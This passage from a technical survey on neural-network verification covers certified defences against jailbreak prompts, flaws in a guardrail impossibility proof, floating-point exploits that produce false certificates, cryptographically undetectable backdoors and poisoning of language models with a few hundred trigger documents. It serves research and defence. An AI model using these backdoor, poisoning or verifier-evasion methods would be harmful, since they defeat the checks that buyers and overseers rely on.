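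0.45 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.70, 0.25 ≤ s₂ ≤ 0.45, 0.20 ≤ s₃ ≤ 0.40

The separate bounds allow s₂ to tie with s₁ at 0.45, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the weights must add up to 1. If s₁ is 0.45 and s₃ is at least 0.20, then s₂ is at most 0.35, and the verifier can complete the proof. Zhang and colleagues keep the constraint that the weights add up to 1 throughout the calculation. Where possible, they also keep the exact products of computed values inside attention instead of replacing them with straight lines.

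The method still struggles with deep models. When bounds were passed from layer to layer, it could no longer certify anything at GPT-2's second layer. It therefore approximates all the preceding layers with one linear function around the prompt, plus an error term. A formula gives a safe upper limit on the error, but this limit is very loose. On a small four-layer test model, it was at least 75 times the error estimated by sampling. The reported results use the sampled estimate instead, doubled for the full GPT-2 runs as a safety margin.

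The percentages below are the share of cases certified, except in the search column, which gives the share in which a search found no counterexample. The share of cases in which the property actually holds can't be higher than the search figure.

| Model and property | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top attention target in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 s |
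| GPT-2, top attention target in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 45 min |
| GPT-2, next token among 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | about 18 s |
| GPT-2, next token in whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | not given | not given |

The row for the whole vocabulary comes closest to a guarantee about the model's behaviour. For 20 of 50 prompts, the most likely next token stays the same (P) for every shift of up to 0.002 in each number of the embeddings (A), provided that the doubled estimate covers the error (T). Zhang and colleagues searched for false certificates in 450 combinations of prompt and radius, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none, which is good evidence for the certificates but not a proof.

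The larger weakness is that the radius is too small. According to the paper's calibration, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other prompt lies inside the box, so the certificate covers no altered prompt that an attacker could type.

They also tried a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, up to 3,500 times as wide as the small box. They could certify some properties over this region, but only for attention in the first layer of a much smaller model.

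Ladner and Althoff also start from synonyms. Their region contains every combination of synonyms in a sentence, which avoids listing the roughly 95 trillion versions of, for example, a 20-word sentence with five choices per word. Researchers fit simplified networks to a model's layers to identify which concepts the model is processing. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far such a network can deviate from the layer it stands in for. They don't try to prove how the model itself behaves.

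In one example, the stand-in's active features indicate that a request concerns growing a pathogen. After a small rewording, they indicate workplace culture, and an auditor relying on the stand-in would let the request through. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest.

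These proofs cover one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle the full model. Ladner and Althoff propose chaining them by showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region already verified for the next. In one case, at the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified region was still only about a fifth of the size needed.

Other work addresses narrower questions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about circuits, which are small parts extracted from a transformer, but explicitly excludes end-to-end verification of arbitrary language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies bounds over embeddings to fairness. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a simpler machine with a finite number of states and tests whether the two match, but its formal guarantees cover only a restricted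 architecture.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) deals with whole outputs. It tests a GPT-2 model trained for one engineering task, turning the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. The method follows possible continuations token by token and adds up their probabilities. If the paths followed so far have a total probability of 95%, including 1% for paths that break a rule, the true probability of breaking the rule is between 1% and 6%. Following more paths narrows this interval. The method works here because a program can check whether a list of operations follows the rules. The interval applies only to one exact input, so it does not cover an attacker who can choose a different one.

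### A small filter in front of a large model

If the language model is too large to verify, a developer can put a small classifier in front of it and verify the classifier instead. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 verification competition takes this approach with small sentence classifiers, and the top two verifiers settled every query on them.

In this design, a fixed program turns each sentence into a short list of numbers. A classifier then labels the sentence according to whether it belongs to a category that needs special handling, such as requests for medical advice. The verifier has to show that every point in a region around known examples gets the same label.

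The proof starts only after a sentence has been converted to numbers, so sentences with the same meaning may fall outside the verified region, and sentences with a different meaning may fall inside it. Marco Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap in *NLP Verification* (2024). Developers can generate paraphrases and count how many land in the region, but this tests the specification rather than proving it correct. The filter also covers only the category it was built for. A flawless detector of medical questions would not stop a request for malware, and it controls whether the model sees a medical question but not how the model answers it.

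### Certificates for altered prompts

Some defences give a guarantee about the text without bounding the network. The best known is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It defends against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it as harmful.

The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of these versions is exactly the original request. So every prompt made by appending up to d tokens to a harmful request (A) gets blocked (P), provided the filter flags the request without the added tokens (T). The proof doesn't depend on the filter's size or design.

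Appending is the easiest case. For a prompt of 100 tokens and up to 20 added ones, these are the numbers of checks needed:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks per prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

No computer could run the checks in the last row, and Ladner and Althoff cite this work when they remark that certified defences scale poorly. More checks also cause more false alarms, because the defence blocks a harmless prompt if any shortened version looks suspicious. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions overlap heavily.

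The weak point is T. If the filter recognises 90% of harmful requests in a test set, the certificate covers those 90%. If an attacker rewords a request instead of adding to it, the result is a new request, which the certificate covers only if the filter recognises it too.

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that a classifier's verdict on a prompt survives a limited number of replaced words. The defence hides most of the words at random, rather than adding noise as it does with pixels, then runs the classifier on many such copies and takes a majority vote. If a prompt has 100 words, the attacker replaces five of them and each copy keeps 10, about 58% of the copies contain none of the replaced words, so the attacker can affect at most 42% of the votes. A verdict with more than 92% of the votes is therefore safe from any five replacements, apart from sampling error. But the classifier has to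 judge the prompt from a tenth of its words. If each copy keeps 30 words instead, 84% of the copies contain a replaced word, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies voting to chatbots. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and has a program judge whether each reply is a jailbreak. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once a certain number of characters change, which is reasonable for the gibberish strings that automated attacks produced at the time. But an attacker can instead write a persuasive request in plain English, which can still work after a few typing errors.

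### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get past them. Guardrails here means all the rules, filters and training meant to keep a model within its developer's policy.

The argument comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026. Vassilev treats prompts as strings of any length. A policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, since anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

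Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. A string of a million zeros has a very short program that prints it, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The unprovable statement in the proof is

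"every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n"

where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number of bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. As there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs and print the first x with a valid proof. The program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the fixed code might take another 100,000. So a program much shorter than a million bits would print x. This contradicts the statement proved about x, so no such proof can exist once n is large enough.

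That much is sound if the checker never accepts a false proof, but it doesn't support Vassilev's next conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how far x can be compressed, not whether x is harmful. Since x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, the policy still blocks x even if x can't be proved incompressible.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a hospital kiosk answers 200 vetted questions, typed exactly as listed, and blocks all other input. The theorem applies to the kiosk because it blocks infinitely many prompts, but no adversarial prompt gets through.

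Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, but its proof has an additional gap. The proof lets n grow far beyond the length of the search program, but any prompt that fits can be printed by a program only slightly longer than the prompt, because the program can simply contain it. Once n exceeds the length of the longest such program, the statement is false for every prompt. A checker can also be long enough to contain a table of all the right answers, which makes the search program long too and removes the contradiction. Such a table would be impractically large, but it is logically possible.

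A theorem about guardrails would need a definition of "harmful" that doesn't depend on the policy. It would also need to require that the system still answer a wide range of useful questions, because otherwise a system could meet the guarantee by blocking everything.

Vassilev's informal case is stronger. Human language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. The competition results are good empirical evidence that current general-purpose models have breaking prompts.

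A breaking prompt can exist and still be impractical to find, just as a long random password is secure because guessing it would take too long. If only one of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts broke a model, blind search would almost certainly not find it. But someone who planted a hidden trigger would already know it, and the competition results suggest that ordinary jailbreaks can often be found quickly. As Vassilev points out, his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a breaking prompt. It also doesn't estimate how much effort the search would take. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have. A system that reached that point would be tamper-resistant in the sense used here.

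### Attackers who hold the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can run it without the developer's filters. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Developers therefore have to build any protection against these attackers into the weights, but fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary safety training.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR, a training method in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the test conditions could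 defeat the safeguards. They warned that such evaluations easily make a defence look more durable than it is.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had, with no detected loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the dangerous knowledge, whereas safety training after pretraining leaves that knowledge in the weights for the attacker to recover. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection if the model can look things up.

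Neither method comes with a certificate. The developers of each method chose a set of attacks, ran them and reported how much training the safeguards withstood. Those results don't cover attacks that use more data, more steps or a better method, and a better method might succeed with less training than the attacks they tried. No certificate could cover an unrestricted attacker either, because someone who can write any value into the weights can turn the model into any other model of the same design, including one trained from the start to do harm. A guarantee would need a limit on the attacker's resources and a proof that every attack within that limit fails.

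## The gap between the proved network and the running one

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula calculated exactly over real numbers. The chip that runs the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32, and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The running program can therefore violate a requirement that was correctly proved for the formula.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

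(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once. A graphics processor splits a sum among many parallel units, so the order can vary from one run to the next.

Rounding can break even simple properties. Some networks use SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives two 32-bit inputs for which the computed value does fall. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

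### Turning rounding errors into counterexamples

An error in the seventh digit matters only if the network's decision is close enough for that error to change it, but an attacker can search for inputs where it is. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this against MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses an optimisation solver. Others had noticed occasional wrong answers from MIPVerify and Reluplex, but according to Jia and Rinard, nobody had tried to produce them systematically.

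The attack in "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" starts with a picture that MIPVerify has proved robust. It dims the picture to a brightness where the verifier can still prove robustness but no longer can if the brightness drops by less than another ten-millionth. It then uses the verifier to find the picture, within the box of allowed changes around the dimmed one, where the right class has the smallest lead over the others. It makes random changes to that picture, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, and keeps the ones that reduce the lead. If rounding errors push the lead below zero, the running network misclassifies a picture that the verifier had proved it would classify correctly.

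Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, using five ways of computing a network's convolutional layers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of the 64 that used the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

All these pictures lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Jia and Rinard reject the solution of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough. It probably would be for an honestly trained network, but a malicious supplier can design a network in which rounding determines the answer.

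Jia and Rinard demonstrated this on CROWN, whose looser bounds had protected it from the first attack. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the borderline versions. They then built a small network with one neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, reaches zero at the worst point of the region but never exceeds it. CROWN proves that this neuron always outputs 0. In the running network, rounding can lift the input slightly above zero, which is enough to change the predicted class because the competing class has a constant score of only 0.0000001. The attack worked with all five ways of computing the network. A supplier could multiply the final scores by ten million to make them look normal, and spread that factor over several layers so that no single weight stands out.

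### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that always contain the network's exact real-number output, despite the verifier's own rounding. A practically sound verifier computes bounds that contain every output the deployed program could produce, given its number format, order of operations and any randomness in that order. Exact arithmetic in the proof doesn't make a verifier practically sound, because the deployed network still rounds.

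A practically sound proof would guarantee that the running program's output satisfies the postcondition (P) for every input in the region that the number format can represent (A). It would assume that the deployed machine calculates as modeled in the proof and uses the weights that the verifier read (T).

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine. The simplest contains a neuron that computes

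16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The large number is 2²⁴, and adding 1 to it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic leaves it unchanged. The neuron therefore outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and other neurons use this output to switch the network between right and wrong answers. A handwritten-digit classifier with this switch scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers call this a deployment-sensitive backdoor because it is triggered by the machine the network runs on, rather than by anything in the input.

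The order of addition can also work as a switch. One network gave these accuracies on the same test digits (Flux is a machine learning library for the programming language Julia):

| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
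| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An engineer who tested this network with PyTorch on a graphics processor, ten images at a time, would find nothing wrong. If the network then received images one at a time from a camera, on the same machine, it would misclassify almost all of them.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on their networks, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, whose method is part of the current competition winner. All eight detected the switch in the table, because ordinary interval bounds happen to cover both of its settings, but missed the switch between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They also missed a network that adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it again. In that order the sum is 512, but if the large number comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the sum is 0. Four verifiers detected an easier version of this network,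 which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

The result for number formats is the stronger evidence because the harmful behaviour appeared in an ordinary 32-bit run. The network with 512 ones did not misbehave in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. A verifier that misses its potential misbehaviour has therefore failed only if verifiers must cover every possible order of addition. Szász and colleagues argue that they must, because it is very hard to work out which orders a complex machine might use.

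### The cost of covering every order

If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, interval bounds are practically sound as long as the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rule. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. A typical neuron in an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products, and there are more than 10⁷⁶ ways to do so. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is known to be.

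A verifier doesn't need the exact extremes, however. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

whatever the order. Here u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 50 numbers whose sizes add up to 10, the limit is about 0.00003. A verifier that widened its bounds by this amount at every neuron could not falsely prove the network with 512 ones safe, because the widened range would include 0. The price is looser bounds in every layer, and so more answers of "unknown". The formula also doesn't cover shortcuts such as the Winograd method, which computes different intermediate values instead of merely reordering a sum.

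Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about where the network runs, because the problem otherwise takes too much computation. T would have to specify the chip, the library version, the number format and the number of inputs processed at once. A library update could then invalidate the proof even if the weights stayed the same. A small controller like ACAS Xu could meet such conditions by running its operations in a fixed order on a single processor core.

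### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. These totals include both false proofs, which are more dangerous, and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for output, which would mean that most of its errors were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 came from the benchmark of small sentence classifiers.

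Rounding also makes it harder to judge the tools' answers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a small tolerance, but this changes the property being checked. The valve network keeps its output below 0.5 for every reading from 0 to 0.5004. If the organisers allowed readings up to 0.0002 outside that range, then 0.5006, where the output is 0.6, would count as a counterexample to a true property. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

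Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of one library. If the output breaks the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample shows that any tool claiming a proof was wrong. If the output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding, so the results in the most borderline cases still depend on the software they chose.

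SoundnessBench tests for false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed because no tool finds a counterexample. Its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, built in counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these queries must be wrong. On the benchmark's 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and the simple search in SuperSimple found none. α,β-CROWN's only wrong or unsupported answer in the regular track came from this benchmark, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. Another benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and 14 of SuperSimple's answers on it were wrong or unsupported.

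### Proofs that a small program can check

A user can avoid having to trust a large verifier by having the verifier output its proof and checking the steps with a much simpler program. For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the proof would record the split at x = 0 and the bound on each side. For a larger network, it would list, for each branch, how to multiply and add the known inequalities to reach an impossible statement such as 0 > 0.5. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic and confirm that the branches cover every case. Because it doesn't have to search for the proof, it can be short enough for a person to inspect.

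Omri Isac, Guy Katz and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published another. Each proof needs an entry for every branch of the search, so a million branches produce a million entries to store and check.

The user still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into inequalities. Checking the proof protects only against bugs in the verifier. The network with 512 ones is safe in exact arithmetic, so a flawless proof in exact arithmetic would still show that it is safe.

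### One definition for running and proving

A network usually passes through several file formats between training and verification, and each conversion can change what it computes. For instance, if a converter pads the edges of an image differently from the original program, the verifier may prove a property of a different network from the one being run. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *TORCHLEAN* by defining the network only once, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They use the same definition to run the network, train it and prove properties about it. Bounds from an outside verifier don't count as proved until Lean has checked them.

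The largest of these checks are still modest. For a classifier with 640 weights that reads 8-by-8-pixel digits, Lean confirmed robustness on 318 of 360 test images, in about 0.03 milliseconds each. Of 30 competition-style queries about larger digit images, George and colleagues proved six in Lean in 14 seconds. An outside program reported 13 proofs in about eight seconds, but Lean had not checked them. Even the six Lean proofs rest partly on trust, because Lean saved time by calculating the bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which its kernel can't verify.

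TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that reproduces rounding bit by bit and can be used in Lean proofs. With this model, one stage in refining a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but Lean doesn't verify the code that runs there, including Nvidia's matrix library cuBLAS. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code matches the Lean definition, and users may test that assumption. Another assumption is that the chip behaves like the bit-by-bit model. Stating these assumptions makes it easier to see what T contains, but T still includes most of the fast software.

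### Verifying the code

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs. Tools for verifying ordinary software already model floating-point rounding, and a developer can export a small network as a program in C, a language common in embedded devices. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer for every program, and for the simplest functions they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

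On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, even though the test layers had at most ten inputs. They also lacked full support for C's mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the exponential. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for the missing functions, but the results barely improved.

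Tools that check the C code improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark gave their developers a target. But they still perform far worse than the neural network verifiers, the best of which settle every ACAS Xu query.

Even a correct proof about C code doesn't cover everything that runs. The compiler, which translates C into the chip's instructions, may reorder additions if the developer has turned on certain speed options. The trusted base therefore includes the compiler, along with the mathematical library and the processor. The proof also doesn't cover a version of the network that runs on a graphics processor, because different code does the arithmetic there.

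### Integer networks

The order of addition doesn't affect the result if the network uses only whole numbers. A 32-bit integer can hold any whole number up to about 2.1 billion, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1 in any order. The verifier and the chip can then compute exactly the same result, provided that no sum exceeds the largest value the integer can hold and both use the same rule for scaling results down between layers.

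Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. The developer restricts the weights and the neurons' outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so the exact result of a layer is always a multiple of a larger known step. If the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it completely. A loose estimate of the error is enough, and the verifier doesn't need to know the order of addition.

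This approach adds little work when the network runs, but coarser numbers can reduce accuracy. The extreme case is a binarised network, in which every weight is +1 or −1. Verification of these networks can be sound and complete, but it is still hard. The 2026 competition had 45 queries on three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, nearly all of them binary. No tool proved any of the queries, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The classifier with only binary weights recognised 81.5% of German signs. The other two, which also had some real-valued weights and used larger images, recognised 95% and 96%.

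Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a less drastic alternative. It stores fractions as integers with a fixed scale, which keeps the rounding error within a known bound. Of the available remedies, integer and fixed-point networks remove the most uncertainty about the arithmetic, and they suit the small controllers that verifiers can already handle. The user still has to trust the compiler, any driver software, the chip and the memory that holds the weights. A flipped bit in that memory can change an integer as badly as a floating-point number.

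## Hidden backdoors and the limits of inspecting a finished model

Exact arithmetic ensures only that the chip runs the network the supplier delivered. The supplier may have built a backdoor into that network, so a buyer who has all the weights would still want proof that it has no backdoor. For small controllers, verification can come close to providing this. If a verifier proves that an ACAS Xu network satisfies a property over the property's whole input range, no trigger in that range can make the network violate it, no matter who trained the network. Larger networks have no such proofs, and for some kinds of networks, cryptographic results rule out any efficient test for backdoors.

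*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may know a secret way to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants. Whether the bank can detect the backdoor depends on what it can inspect.

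### A trigger that only the supplier can produce

A digital signature scheme gives a signer a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

To build the backdoor, the company splits each input into two parts. Part m holds nearly all the information, and part z holds digits too small to matter. The company then adds a signature check to the original classifier h:

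output = the opposite of h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

The company triggers the backdoor by signing m and writing the signature into z. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

A 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 brightness values in a colour photograph. About half of those bits will already match the signature, so the trigger changes around 256 values by one level each, which nobody would see.

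This construction works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is one of the mildest assumptions in cryptography. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

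The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from a buyer who reads the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to disguise the signature check, and a buyer who recognised it could remove it. Some signature checks fit into a network of only four layers, though, so they could run alongside a larger network's layers without making it deeper. Even a buyer who found the check could not produce an input that passes it.

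Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer, so that ordinary gradient training never changes it. The rewritten network computes the same function but has enough redundancy that altering any single weight does not affect its output. The gradient is therefore zero, whatever the training objective.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

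Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a backdoor that survives full inspection, but only in a much narrower class of models. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. Training sets only the output weights. Hidden neuron i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the neuron's random weights, and bᵢ is a random shift. The sign of the weighted sum of all the neurons gives the class.

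The cosine changes sign whenever the value in the outer brackets rises by any whole number plus a half. Suppose the company picks a secret vector k and draws the random weights so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half for every neuron. Adding k to any input then flips the sign of every neuron's output, which flips the predicted class.

In a network with a single input and k = 1, anyone would notice that all the weights lie near values such as −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With many inputs, the pattern appears only along the secret direction, and the weights otherwise look like Gaussian noise. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on the difficulty of these problems.

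If those problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A cryptographic proof of training would therefore miss this backdoor unless it also covered how the company generated those numbers.

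The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of fixed random cosine neurons. A similar theorem covers one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, under a different hardness assumption. Developers normally train their hidden layers too, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive such training. The cosine backdoor is easy to steal, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k.

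*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness of the cosine backdoor: an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better. The paper proposes a construction that works in deep networks and gives the key holder a provable advantage. The network's first layer multiplies whole-number inputs by a random matrix to produce fewer outputs. As a result, some changes to the input barely affect the layer's output, but finding such a change is a hard cryptographic problem. The supplier chooses a change z in advance, then draws a matrix that nearly cancels it. For any input x, the network therefore gives almost the same output for x and x + z, which could lead a detector to miss something or raise a false alarm.

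Honest matrices have such changes too, so planting one hardly affects the statistics. Even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish backdoored from honest networks only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses n = 10,000 inputs to m = 100 numbers, that advantage is about 0.1, so the theorem does not rule out a test that does slightly better than guessing. The theorem also requires that the first layer stays frozen during training, the inputs come from a limited range, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Current language models don't have a frozen random first layer of this kind.

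### Triggers inside and outside a certified radius

A robustness certificate holds for the network as it is, regardless of who trained it. If a sound method certifies an input at radius r, no trigger that changes this input by less than r can change its class. The certificate doesn't exclude larger triggers or triggers applied to other inputs.

In the backdoored cosine network, every input has a triggered version close by, so a sound method can't certify any input at a radius that includes that version. An efficient sound method must also fail at that radius on almost all honestly trained networks of this kind, even robust ones, because certifying them would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. The loss may be small for cosine networks, because Bogdanov and colleagues'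 observation suggests that even the honestly trained ones are not robust at that radius. However, the same argument would apply to any training method for which somebody finds an undetectable backdoor.

With the signature backdoor, a verifier would have to forge a signature to find a counterexample, so it would time out. This wouldn't look suspicious, since verifiers also time out on many image classifiers without backdoors.

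Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by building a new classifier whose certificates are valid for any base classifier. In the photograph example, the signature changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about √256/255 ≈ 0.06. If the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.5 for the original picture, it returns the same class with or without the signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a defence of this type and warn that it works only if the defender knows a limit on the trigger's size. A supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, with an error-correcting code so that the signature can be recovered despite the noise.

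A certificate can also be valid for a wrong answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a supplier with a secret list of favoured people. If the supplier makes the detector pass every tax return close to theirs, smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Outsiders may be able to get text into a model's training data, though most can't choose its weights or random numbers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger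 phrase and several hundred random tokens.

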